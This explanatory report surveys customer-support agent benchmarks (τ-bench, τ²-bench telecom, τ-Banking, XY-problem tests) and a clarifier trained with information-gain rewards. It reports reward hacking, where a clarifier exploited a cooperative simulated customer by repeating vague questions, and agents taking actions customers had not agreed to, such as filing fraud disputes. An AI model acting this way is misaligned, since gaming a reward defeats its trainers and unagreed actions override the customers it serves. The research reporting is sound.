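They then replaced the simulated customers with people on 18 of the tasks. They chose the tasks evenly from six levels of difficulty, ranging from those GPT-4o had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had always solved, so its average with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the United States, its average was 45.2%, but the results differed more at individual levels. GPT-4o succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had never solved with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on those it had solved in three runs out of five.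 Chance explains part of this, since GPT-4o may have failed a task five times in a row through bad luck, and such a task will tend to look easier when someone tries it again.

Average success rates can also hide poor performance for some groups of users. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though Seshadri and colleagues could recruit only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. Differences between young participants in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States were not statistically significant.

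In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 original tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, whereas people pushed back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

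Early and complete answers remove much of the difficulty of working out a user's goal. UserBench's simulated travellers had the opposite fault, hinting at what they wanted, so a simulator's realism depends heavily on what its designers tell it to hold back.

The people in both studies were also role-playing from written instructions that told them what they wanted, and they had no order or flight of their own at stake. A customer who is actually unsure whether to travel on Friday might be harder to help than the participants or the simulators.

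Zhou and colleagues also asked participants to rate each conversation, and found that the ratings were only weakly related to whether the database matched the answer key. Simulated customers gave higher ratings than the participants did, and GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall rating by 18% of the scale. The survey let people distinguish an agent that failed from one that correctly explained that a rule prevented the request. In the database check, a correct refusal scores the same as a completed refund, although the refused customer may still need help.

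## Telephone troubleshooting in τ²-bench, where the customer must act

A customer who tells a phone company "I have no mobile data" has made the goal clear enough, but usually doesn't know the cause of the problem. In the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench, the agent has to find out what the customer wants and can then make the changes itself. In the telephone tasks of τ²-bench, it has to find out what is wrong, and many of the relevant settings are on a phone that only the customer can see and touch.

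Barres and colleagues built this situation into the telecom tasks of τ²-bench in 2025. The agent has 13 tools for the company's records. The simulated customer has 30 tools for an imaginary phone, half for reading something, such as the status bar, and half for changing something. These are some of the causes that the agent's manual gives for missing data:

| Possible cause | Who can see it | Who can put it right |
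|---|---|---|
| Airplane mode is on | Customer | Customer |
| The mobile data switch is off | Customer | Customer |
| Customer is abroad, roaming is off on the phone | Customer | Customer |
| Customer is abroad, roaming is off on the company's side | Agent | Agent |
| The month's data has run out | Agent | Agent, once the customer agrees to buy data or change plan |
| The line is under suspension for an unpaid bill | Agent | Both |

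Lifting a suspension requires both the agent and the customer to act. The agent checks that the bill is overdue and sends a payment request, the customer pays, the agent confirms the payment and lifts the suspension, and the customer restarts the phone. But the business rules forbid lifting a suspension once the line's contract has expired, even if the customer has paid everything. The agent should therefore check the contract date first, or the customer may pay expecting the phone to work again.

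Most of the other steps are easy to reverse, because a customer can flip a switch back. But buying data costs money, and a handover ends the agent's part in the conversation. The manual therefore requires the agent to try every available repair before handing over, except in cases that must go to a person, such as a SIM card locked by wrong PIN entries. The airplane mode tool reverses the current setting, so the agent may cause the fault it is trying to fix if it has the customer use the tool without first asking whether airplane mode is on.

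### A fault beneath a fault

Picture messages need mobile data, and mobile data needs basic service. Suppose a customer on holiday complains that photos won't send. Under the manual, the diagnosis could run like this:

1. The agent finds the account. The line is active and has data left, but roaming is off on the company's side.
2. The agent asks what the status bar shows. Airplane mode is on. The customer turns it off and signal bars appear, so basic service works. Photos still won't send.
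3. The agent asks for a speed test, which finds no connection. It asks whether the customer is abroad, enables roaming on the line at no charge, and has the customer turn roaming on in the phone. A second speed test succeeds. Photos still won't send.
4. The agent turns to faults that affect only picture messages. The phone is on a 4G network, its settings include the address of the picture-message server, and Wi-Fi calling is off. But the messaging app has no permission to open stored files. The customer grants it, and a photo goes through.

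The repairs in steps 2 and 3 were correct but did not resolve the customer's complaint. An agent that judged them only by the complaint would count them as failures and might reverse them or give up. The agent needs a separate test at each level, with signal bars for service and a speed test for data. It also needs to work upwards, because granting the app's permission first would have fixed a real fault without any visible result.

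The customer may still have preferences that the agent has to discover. One sample customer complains of slow mobile internet and will accept only an "excellent" speed test result. He is willing to buy 2 GB more data but not to change his plan, and the agent learns this only if it offers him the choice.

### Two players who each see part of the world

The voicemail system's planning model had a single decision-maker. Barres and colleagues use a version for several, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), in which each player acts on a shared world while seeing only part of it. In the telecom tasks it has these parts:

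- The state consists of the company's records, the phone's settings and everything that has happened in the conversation.
- On each turn, one player either calls a tool or sends a message.
- A player observes the results of its own tool calls and the messages it receives. The agent never sees the phone's readings, only what the customer writes about them.
- The transition function determines what each action changes. When the agent enables roaming in the company's records, for example, the customer's phone becomes able to connect abroad.
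- The reward is a single score for both players, based on whether the problem is fixed at the end.

The benchmark uses this model to define the simulation, not to compute the best plan. By design, the simulated customer may use a tool only when the agent asks, performs one action at a time, and does not try to work out the solution. The agent does all the planning but depends on the customer to carry out much of the plan and report what happened.

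Customers can leave things out when they report what their phone shows. In one sample conversation, a customer with no service checks his connection status, which shows that airplane mode is on and the SIM card is invalid. He tells the agent about airplane mode and the missing signal bars but not about the SIM card. The agent has him turn airplane mode off, learns that there is still no signal, and needs another exchange to discover the SIM fault. Reinserting the card restores service. An agent that could read the phone directly would have known about both faults after the first check.

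### Tasks built from small faults

Sierra's team wrote the original airline and retail tasks by hand, which led to faulty answer keys. For telecom, Barres and colleagues defined small faults and had software combine them into tasks. Each fault comes with actions that create it, actions that repair it, and checks that the repair worked. For airplane mode, one action turns it on before the conversation, another turns it off, and a check confirms that the phone has service.

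τ²-bench sorts its telephone faults into 15 groups, putting two faults in the same group if they cannot occur together. Taking at most one fault from each group produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them, with two to nine faults each. Software confirmed that each task could be solved and stayed unsolved until the last repair. On average the repairs take 2.3 actions for basic service, 4.3 for mobile data and 6.0 for picture messages, and the longest takes 12.

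Grading in telecom depends only on whether the phone works at the end, so an agent can pass by any route. This avoids disputes like the one over the airline customer with a basic economy ticket. But it is lenient, because an agent could pass even if it sold the customer extra data before noticing that airplane mode was on.

### Planning the repair and guiding the customer

In 2025, GPT-4.1 had a pass^1 of 34% on the telecom tasks, far below its retail and airline scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 49%, about the same as its airline score, but its results fell faster over repeated trials.

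To find out why, Barres and colleagues ran the tasks again without a customer. The agent received a written summary of the problem and operated the phone as well as the company's systems. The scores without a customer below come from adding the reported drops of 18 and 25 points to the ordinary scores:

| Model | Guiding a customer | Operating everything itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 52% |
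| o4-mini | 42% | 67% |

The difference is an estimate of how much harder the task is when the agent has to work through another person. The estimate is probably a little high, because the written summary also described what would count as a solution, which the agent otherwise has to learn from the customer.

Barres and colleagues call communication and coordination the critical bottleneck. For GPT-4.1, planning appears to have been at least as large a problem, since the model failed nearly half of the tasks even when it had no customer to guide. Removing the customer raised agents' scores by 30 to 40 points on short repairs, but by less than 20 points on repairs of more than seven actions, where agents guiding a customer scored close to zero. These models therefore failed long repairs mostly because of planning.

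In another test, the agent guided a customer and received the correct sequence of actions for both of them. This isolates the task of carrying out a known plan through another person. Both models improved, o4-mini more than GPT-4.1, so working out the plan had been part of their difficulty.

The team also rewrote the manual, replacing its descriptions of each fault and repair with a workflow for each type of problem. This slightly raised scores both with and without a customer. But when the agent already had the correct plan, the workflow lowered the scores of both models. Barres and colleagues suspect that the workflow confused them. The plan listed only the necessary actions, while the workflow included checks along the way, so the two may have conflicted. A company that gives its agent a procedure for a particular case should probably make clear that the procedure overrides the general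 manual.

### Near the ceiling by 2026

The best models now complete almost all of these tasks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports a score of 98.7% for that model, and Anthropic reports an average of 99.25% over five trials for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 98.0% for GPT-5.5 and 92.8% for the slightly older GPT-5.4.

OpenAI added a brief, generally helpful instruction to the prompts for GPT-5.2 but used the original prompts for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. It excluded other developers' results from its comparison because they had adjusted their prompts. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, which suggests that such an instruction can add several points. That effect is small compared with the rise from 34%, and the telecom tasks have not become easier. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports that the benchmark's latest release corrected more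 than 75 airline and retail tasks but kept the original telecom implementation.

Claude Opus 4.6's score of 99.25% on 114 tasks, each run five times, means that four or five of the 570 conversations failed. It must therefore have completed at least 95% of the tasks in all five trials, so it cannot be failing most of the long repairs, as the 2025 models did.

Telecom was the hardest of the three domains for GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.2 scores nearly 17 points higher on telecom than on retail, where it scores 82.0%. This is probably because a phone fault has a definite cause, which the agent can find by following the manual, and a repair that software can check. Retail tasks depend more on the customer's preferences, and their answer keys are harder to get right.

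Models have solved diagnosis only when they have a complete manual and a customer who does as asked and reports honestly. Spoken conversations are still harder. Sierra's *τ-voice*, which runs the τ-bench tasks as live spoken conversations, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, still well below the best text agents' scores. Many people with a broken data connection will phone for help, so text scores alone overstate how ready an agent is for this work.

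### Customers who know less

Each telecom task has one of three settings for the customer's personality. The "easy" customer is a 41-year-old office administrator who knows the basic settings and is patient. The "hard" customer is a 64-year-old retired librarian who is unfamiliar with terms like "VPN", shares information only when asked, and worries that restarting the phone will delete photos of the grandchildren. The third setting gives no description of the customer.

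The 2025 agents did better with the easy customers than with the hard ones. With customers who had no described personality, they did about as badly as with the hard ones, or worse. But Barres and colleagues assigned the personalities to tasks at random, so each type of customer had a different set of about 38 tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

The τ²-bench paper also acknowledges that the benchmark does not properly represent the gap between an expert and a novice. A human expert works out what the customer believes about the phone and adapts the explanation. In the simulation, the librarian may be anxious, but when she reinserts the SIM card, the tool does it perfectly, so she can't take out the wrong card or mistake Wi-Fi bars for a phone signal.

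*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of different customers getting different tasks by running each task twice, changing only whether the simulated customer is an expert or a non-expert. It applies the same two customer descriptions to any kind of task, including some from τ²-bench. It also measures progress per turn, which is the share of subgoals achieved divided by the number of turns taken. An agent that achieves every subgoal in 8 turns with an expert and in 16 with a non-expert scores 1/8 and 1/16, whereas a pass rate would treat the two conversations as equal. The measure assumes that an agent can't lose a subgoal once it has achieved it, which fits phone troubleshooting poorly because a customer can switch airplane mode back on by mistake.

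Telling an agent about the customer, such as how experienced they are, does not always help. *MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with telecom and retail customers by text and voice under three conditions. The agent received no information about the customer, a fixed description, or a profile that a language model kept updating from recent messages. With novices in telecom, the fixed description lowered the pass rate in both text and voice. Purwar and Choudhary attribute this to the customer's needs changing during the conversation, as when someone who began calmly becomes frustrated after two failed repairs.

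The updated profile worked better for novices than the fixed description, but its advantage over no information is doubtful. On the paper's combined telecom score, which covers all types of customer, agents with no information scored 0.437, compared with 0.420 for the updated profile and 0.396 for the fixed description. A good agent can probably learn what it needs from the customer's replies, such as a confused answer to "check your APN settings".

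The same experiment measured how often agents asked for confirmation before risky actions such as charges and plan changes. In telecom they asked in 16% to 27% of the cases that needed it, compared with 36% to 49% in retail. The business rules may explain part of the gap. Telecom agents have to confirm prices but, unlike retail agents, have no general rule to confirm every write action.

However, the language model that judged these conversations was inconsistent. When an agent correctly diagnosed a locked SIM card and transferred the customer to a person, as the manual requires, the judge sometimes recorded a success and sometimes a failure in nearly identical conversations. Rewriting the judge's instructions resolved only some of these cases. Harder problems lead to more transfers, so this kind of grading is least reliable for customers with the hardest problems.

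## Bank support in τ-Banking, where the stated request may be the wrong action

In March 2026, Sierra released τ-Banking, a set of support tasks for an imaginary bank. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with the example of a customer who has lost a wallet and asks the bank to freeze the card that was in it. The rules for that card, together with the account's transaction history, require the agent to cancel it instead, even though a freeze looks helpful and safe because the bank can reverse it later.

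In τ-bench's airline, retail and telephone tasks, the agent's instructions contain the business rules. In τ-Banking, the agent gets only general instructions and has to find the rest in the bank's documents while the customer waits. Nothing in the customer's message shows that freezing is the wrong action, and the customer probably doesn't know it either.

### From a frozen card to a cancelled one

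To discover that the card needs cancelling, the agent has to combine facts from the customer, the bank's records and its documents, roughly in this order:

1. The agent checks the customer's identity. The customer must correctly give two of four details: date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A name is not enough.
2. It looks up the customer's accounts and cards, and asks which cards were in the wallet.
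3. It searches the documents for the procedure on lost cards and for the rules that apply to this kind of account.
4. It compares the account's transactions with those rules.
5. It finds the tool for cancelling a card, explains why freezing is not enough, and cancels the card.
6. It orders a replacement if the rules allow one yet.

An agent that took the request literally would stop at step 3, as soon as a search found the tool for freezing cards. The customer would hear that the bank had done what they asked and would have no reason to write again.

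Shi and colleagues also include a longer conversation, with GPT-5.2 as the agent, in which a customer thinks they have lost a wallet containing two debit cards from different accounts. The agent suggests freezing both cards while the customer keeps looking. It then notices a credit card in the records, which the customer had forgotten, and asks whether it was in the wallet too. Later the customer gives up the search and asks to cancel the debit cards. One of the accounts requires a 48-hour wait between closing a card and ordering a new one, so the longer that card stays frozen before it is closed, the later its replacement arrives.

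Freezing was a sensible first step in this conversation because the wallet might still have turned up and the bank could reverse the freeze, but it would not have been enough on its own.

The simulated customers can change the facts partway through a conversation. Their instructions contain conditions that depend on what the agent does, and a language model improvises the rest. If the agent freezes all three of one customer's debit cards, the customer reports finding one of them in a jacket pocket. If the agent had cancelled all three at the start, the customer could no longer use the card they found.

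Only the customer can say whether the wallet is gone, and cancelling a card is permanent. So unless the rules call for immediate cancellation, the agent should freeze the cards first, then read the rules and transactions before closing anything. It also has to be ready to treat each card differently.

### Rules and tools that the agent must find

The bank's library contains 698 documents with about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in total. They cover fees, interest rates and internal procedures, such as what to do when a customer wants to close an account. The 97 tasks require an average of 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls each, and the longest requires 33 calls.

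The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 are described only in the documents, and the agent has to find a tool's exact name and unlock it before calling it. Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* that the names end in random digits, as in "close_bank_account_7392", so a model cannot guess them. An agent that never finds the right document therefore can't take the right action, even if it understands what the customer needs.

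Language models wrote most of the library from a single table of products and values, and people then edited it. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each task could be solved using only the documents listed for it. The documents therefore rarely conflict by accident. A real bank's documents probably conflict more often, which would make the tasks harder.

### When the customer asks for the wrong thing

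In one task, Yuki Nakamura asks to close a credit card because the annual fee is too high. The bank's procedure requires the agent to check for open disputes, replacement cards on order and an unpaid balance. Nakamura owes $75 and agrees to pay it from a checking account. The agent then checks whether, in the past year, Nakamura has already given a reason for closing the card, asks for the reason, and records it. The bank can waive the fee for a year for people who object to it and have been customers for at least two years, and Nakamura has held the card for three. The simulated customer doesn't know the waiver exists, so they will accept it if offered but never ask for it.

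The customer asks to close the card, but their goal is to stop paying the fee. An agent that closes the card fails the task, even if it does so promptly and politely. The procedure also serves the bank's interest in retaining customers. A real customer who complains about the fee may have already decided to leave, and would then find retention offers a nuisance. The procedure limits this by having the agent skip the offers if the customer gave a reason for closing within the past year.

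Asking the customer to choose an action would not always help. In an airline task from *Beyond Oracle Communication*, a customer with a basic economy booking says they are "changing, not canceling". That describes the goal accurately, but the airline's rules require a cancellation to achieve it. The agent learns this only when the test rejects its first attempt. It would do better to ask what the customer wants to end up with, then work out the steps from the rules.

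Sometimes a customer makes valid requests in the wrong order. Jordan Chen asks the bank to close a savings account, open a business checking account, close a personal checking account and then open a new savings account. The bank won't open a business account for a customer who has a closed account. To open a savings account, a customer must also have an account that is at least 14 days old, and closing the personal checking account would leave Chen with only a 12-day-old one. So the agent must open both new accounts before closing the old ones. Chen objects that it makes more sense to "clean up before adding new stuff", but agrees once the agent explains the rules.

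### What the models achieved at launch

Shi and colleagues tested several ways of searching the library, including keyword search, search by similarity of meaning, and a terminal in which the agent explores the documents as files. They also tested the models without any search, by putting the documents that each task needed directly into the prompt. These are the pass^1 scores:

| Model | Searching with a terminal | Needed documents supplied |
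|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 11.6% | 15.7% |

Among agents that had to search for documents, GPT-5.2 with semantic search had the highest pass^4 (the chance of succeeding in all four trials), at 13.4%. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 26.8% when it was given the documents.

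Mistakes by the simulated customers explain little of this. Reviewers read 194 of the conversations and found only four in which such a mistake could have prevented success.

Claude Opus 4.5 failed about 60% of the time even when its prompt contained every necessary document, so better search alone could not have fixed most of its failures. It also had to apply the rules correctly, often to many actions in a row. Lim and colleagues report that the median task requires eight correct changes to the bank's records. An agent that got each change right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass such a task only 66% of the time.

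Search still matters, since the same model's pass rate was 15 percentage points lower when it had to find the documents itself. But finding more documents did not always mean passing more tasks. Using the same semantic search, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the needed documents and passed 18.3% of tasks, while GPT-5.2 found 43% and passed 23.5%. Putting the whole library into the prompt gave a pass^1 of no more than 12%, so irrelevant documents can hurt performance even when the prompt also contains the right ones.

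The test with supplied documents is less informative about how well models infer customers' goals. A model that receives the procedure for retaining customers along with Nakamura's request has a strong hint that closing the card may not be the best outcome. Supplying the documents therefore makes the goal easier to infer, in addition to removing the need to search. The remaining failures are failures to use the documents, and they don't show how often a model misjudged what the customer wanted.

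### Early guesses and long searches

Shi and colleagues used language models to explain the failures and group the explanations. The largest of the four groups they highlight, at about 23%, covers inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions about unclear requests. For example, when a customer asks which account offers the highest referral bonus, many agents assume the customer means credit cards and recommend several, although the bank also pays referral bonuses on other kinds of account. An agent could settle this by asking which kind the customer means or by running one more search, since the request already covers every account.

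Other agents believed the customer too readily. In one task, the agent files a dispute over a transaction, and the system reports the dispute as under review. The customer later says that all the disputes have been approved and asks for the money. Many agents paid without checking. This caused about 4% of failures. An agent has to rely on the customer for what they want, but it should look up anything the bank's records can show.

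When a request was unclear, some models committed to an early guess, as models do in conversations without tools. Others switched between unfocused searches. Shi and colleagues give this as one common reason for a large difference in speed. With terminal search, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about equally often, but GPT-5.2 took about 26 minutes per task and Claude Opus 4.5 about three. GPT-5.2 ran about 2.3 times as many commands and used about 1.7 times as many tokens. Its median reply took just over three minutes, long enough for many customers to leave the chat.

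The ninefold difference is a poor measure of how much time unfocused searching adds, though. When both models had the documents and nothing to search for, GPT-5.2 still took 19 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 just over two, so most of the gap must come from longer reasoning or slower servers. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their timings depend on the companies running the models. The number of searches is better evidence of unfocused searching. With the ordinary search tools, GPT-5.2 searched about 18.5 times per task and Claude Opus 4.5 about 8.7. GPT-5.2 also cost less, at $2.15 per task with terminal search compared with $4.36, so a company that looked only at its bill might not notice how long its customers were waiting.

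### Scores since March 2026

In Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update on the benchmark, GPT-5.5 leads with a pass^1 of 37.4% and a pass^4 of 20.6%. It gained 12 points over GPT-5.2 while searching about half as often, 9.1 times per task compared with 19.4. Sierra attributes this to more precise queries. One query combined the codes for transferring a call with the words "customer frustrated demands human medical emergency" and found the right internal document on the first attempt.

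Sierra also found that the strongest agents kept searching when the conversation changed. If a customer became frustrated, GPT-5.5 searched again for the correct way to escalate the problem, while weaker models kept to their original plan. The strongest agents also stopped after completing the required actions, while many models went on to do something the customer had not agreed to, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

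The best published scores are now higher. The *τ³-Banking Benchmark* from Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests AI models, lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5% as of December 2026. These models are effectively tied, since the benchmark has 97 tasks and each is worth about one percentage point in a single run.

Scores from different sources are hard to compare because they depend partly on which search tools the model gets. Sierra's recent tests give each model keyword search, search by meaning and a terminal. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the test, provides only a text-matching tool by default and carries a warning that its banking scores are not directly comparable with the public leaderboard. The tasks are also public, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. Artificial Analysis has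 since replaced τ-Banking in its general index with a broader test whose tasks are private, partly to prevent gaming.

Even so, the best score is now well above the 39.7% that Claude Opus 4.5 achieved in March when given the documents. Better search alone could have raised the March models' scores at most to about what they achieved with the documents supplied, so the newer models have probably also become better at using what they find.

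The agent's design matters as well as the model. In *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), AI systems built customer service agents from a business's records. The best system, Claude Opus 5, built agents that passed 23.9% of the test conversations, while agents written by experts passed 82.2%. Banking accounts for 35 of the 53 building tasks. If the expert figure weights all tasks equally, the experts' banking agents must have passed at least 73%, even if their other agents never failed. The conversations differ from those in τ-Banking, so the expert result doesn't set an upper limit on τ-Banking scores. But an expert can write procedures like Nakamura's into an agent beforehand, which leaves the agent less to discover while the customer waits.

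### Better goal inference or better search?

No published study shows whether the gains on τ-Banking come from better searching or from a better understanding of what customers mean. Shi and colleagues count poor searching and wrong assumptions about the customer's meaning together in their largest category of failures, so a drop in that category would not show which had improved.

Lim and colleagues tested five other, lighter-weight models both with the needed documents supplied and with the models having to search for them. DeepSeek-v4-Flash passed 52.7% of tasks when it was given the documents and 14.7% when it had to search. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 25.0% and 6.2%. Each model attempted each task once in each setting, and the search tool was small, so these figures probably overstate how much a well-equipped agent would lose by having to search. They also don't settle the question of goals,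 for the same reason as in the original test.

The researchers also added about 4,600 tokens of written guidance to the prompt, covering the order of banking procedures, how to talk to customers and how to search. When the agent had to search, the same model did better with the guidance on 37 tasks and worse on 22. When the agent already had the documents, it did better with the guidance on 36 tasks and worse on 49. The guidance seems to help mainly by replacing knowledge that the agent failed to find.

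*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes an agent that learns from its mistakes while its search tool stays the same. After each failed task, the agent received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule for similar situations into a memory it could search later. Over four attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 5's average success rate rose from 24.8% to 39.7%. A rule that links a kind of request to the right action might well help an agent recognise what a customer needs. But the rule also records the procedure, and the agent met the same customers again, so the gain could come from remembering the answers.

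*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to isolating the customer's goal, though it uses a different set of tasks. It studies what programmers call the XY problem, in which a person asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y. It leaves the airline, retail and telephone tasks of τ²-bench unchanged except that the simulated customer also suggests a plausible but wrong action, such as upgrading to business class to solve a problem with a booking. If the agent objects, the customer accepts its advice.

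| Model | Original tasks | With a misleading suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 91.4% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85.6% | 53.8% |

These agents have the business rules from the start, so poor document search cannot explain the losses. Scores fell further when customers demanded a detailed explanation before accepting a better solution. Instructions that warned the agent about the XY problem recovered only part of the loss.

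The customers in Wu and colleagues' experiment still state their original request along with the bad suggestion, which makes them easier to help than Nakamura, who asks only to close the card. Not every failure in the experiment is a failure to understand the goal, since an agent might see what the customer needs and still give in to the suggestion.

A direct test on τ-Banking would give the agent the needed documents in every case, keep the correct actions the same, and change only how much the customer reveals. In one version, Nakamura would ask to close the card, as in the current task. In another, Nakamura would add, "I'd keep it if I didn't have to pay the fee." The difference in success rate would measure how much the agent's performance drops when it has to infer the goal.

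## Training a support agent to ask useful questions

Su and Cardie's models could recognise an ambiguous question but answered it anyway, so the fault probably lies in their training. The usual way of training a chat model would produce this behaviour. A developer collects pairs of replies to the same message, has raters pick the better reply in each pair, and trains the model to write replies like the ones they chose. The raters see the conversation so far and the two replies, but not what happens afterwards.

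Suppose a rater compares two replies to "I need to move my flight to Friday". One confirms a seat on a Friday morning flight. The other asks whether the customer still needs to travel and, if so, whether they have to arrive by a certain time. Many raters will prefer the confirmation because it looks like finished work and the question looks like a delay. They don't see what happens afterwards, such as a customer losing a £150 refund because the agent changed the flight without asking.

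*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) has raters judge the result a reply leads to instead of the reply itself. The method simulates the user's next message and the model's answer to it, then labels the reply that leads to the better result as preferred. In the flight example, that reply is the question. If nearly every customer had a postponed meeting, it could be the confirmation, so the same labels can also teach a model when not to ask. On general questions, models trained this way did better than models trained on single replies. The method still needs someone to judge the final answer, and it simulates only one exchange ahead.

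### The information in an answer

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, score the question itself, and they do it on customer support tasks. They start from a standard measure of uncertainty, entropy. If a system assigns probability p to each possible goal, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. It is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all goals are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy, on average:

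I(G; A | Q, x) = E_A [ H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, Q the question, A the customer's answer, G the goal and H the entropy. The average is over the answers the customer might give.

Suppose half the customers who ask to move a flight to Friday have a postponed meeting, a quarter have a wedding to reach, and a quarter would rather not travel at all. The entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits. If customers answer clearly and truthfully, four possible questions compare like this:

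| Question | Which customers the answer separates | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall I move it to Friday?" | None, since all three say yes | 0 |
| "Do you still want to travel?" | The reluctant traveller from the other two | 0.81 |
| "Is there a time you have to arrive by?" | The wedding guest from the other two | 0.81 |
| "What is the change for?" | All three | 1.5 |

For the second question, a quarter of customers say no, which removes all doubt. The other three quarters say yes, and among them the probabilities are two thirds for the meeting and one third for the wedding, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. The average entropy left is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits, so the gain is 0.81 bits.

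The second and third questions have the same information gain, although one protects a refund and the other a place at a wedding. Information gain measures how much the agent learns but not how serious each mistake would be, which the voicemail calculation did include. It also gives no way to weigh 0.81 bits against the customer's patience.

### A training signal from the true goal

An agent can't compute this gain directly, because a customer's goal and answer can be any piece of text. In τ-bench, however, every simulated customer has a written goal. Deng and colleagues therefore measure only how probable a language model finds that one goal, before and after the question. Software feeds the model the text of the true goal and records the probability it gives to each token in turn. The reward for a question is

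R = (1/L) Σⱼ log P(gⱼ | x, Q, A, g₁…gⱼ₋₁) − (1/L) Σⱼ log P(gⱼ | x, g₁…gⱼ₋₁)

where g₁ to g_L are the tokens of the goal. Dividing by L, the number of tokens, puts long and short goals on the same scale.

The flight example shows why the reward needs only each customer's true goal. Suppose the agent asks, "Do you still want to travel?" If the customer is the reluctant traveller, the probability of the true goal rises from 0.25 to 1, a gain of 2 bits. For either of the others, it rises by a third, a gain of 0.415 bits. The average over the customers is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415 = 0.81 bits, the same as before. Training a model on this reward over many customers therefore maximises the expected gain without listing the possible goals, provided the model's beliefs match the real mix of customers.

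One customer in the training data, Olivia Lopez, wants to exchange black synthetic sneakers in size 6 for grey leather ones in size 10, using a gift card. Needlessly asking whether she still wanted the exchange moved the average log-probability of her goal from −3.26 to −3.32, a reward of −0.05, which is worse than the zero reward for asking nothing. Asking how she wanted to pay moved it to −2.62, a reward of 0.65, so each token of her goal became about 1.9 times as likely on average. Her answer to the second question also repeated the size, colour and material of the old shoes, so the gift card may not account for the whole gain.

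The model that learns from these rewards is a small "clarifier" with 1.7 billion parameters, which works alongside the support agent. After each tool call it reads the conversation and either stays silent or writes one question. Its instructions forbid questions about anything the tools could retrieve. Training uses 2,676 points from τ-bench conversations, and at each point it has four steps:

1. The clarifier writes several candidate outputs.
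2. A simulated customer who knows the full goal answers each question.
3. The clarifier model scores the true goal with and without each exchange, which gives the rewards.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm makes the outputs with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely.

In early runs, the clarifier learned to exploit the simulated customer, who was so cooperative that repeating a question like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" kept drawing out the next part of the hidden goal. Deng and colleagues then wrote a stricter customer for training, who answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked," but they went back to the ordinary customer for the final tests. UserBench's travellers turn away vague questions much as the stricter customer does.

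### Results on τ-bench

The clarifier trained only on retail conversations. Deng and colleagues tested it on 115 other retail tasks and on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, with customers whose opening messages were vague. They paired it with five different agents and also tried an untrained clarifier with 8 billion parameters. These are pass^1 scores, averaged over the two domains:

| Agent | No clarifier | Untrained, larger clarifier | Trained clarifier |
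|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.4% | 11.9% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7% | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.7% | 34.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.3% | 39.6% | 39.7% |
| GLM-4-32B | 15.0% | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Average | 23.6% | 23.0% | 27.0% |
| Questions per task | 0 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

(Deng and colleagues give the last average as 27.3%, but the five agents' figures average 27.0%.) The trained clarifier improved every agent in both domains while asking less than half as many questions as the untrained one, and it lengthened conversations by only 0.3 steps. The improvement is small, at 1.4 points on retail (fewer than two tasks per agent) and 5.4 points on airline (fewer than three).

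These agents failed mostly for reasons other than missing information. When the customer explained everything in the first message, the Qwen3-8B agent still passed only 18.0% of tasks, compared with 17.8% when a vague customer was paired with the clarifier. Full information up front is not a strict ceiling, because the success rate exceeded 21% in another test that varied how many questions the clarifier could ask. In that test, success rose as the question limit increased to a moderate level, then levelled off or fell. Even the best agent in the table passed only 40% of tasks, about half the rate that leading models achieve on τ-bench in 2026. The stronger agents gained more from the answers, but stronger models may also ask more of the right questions without help.

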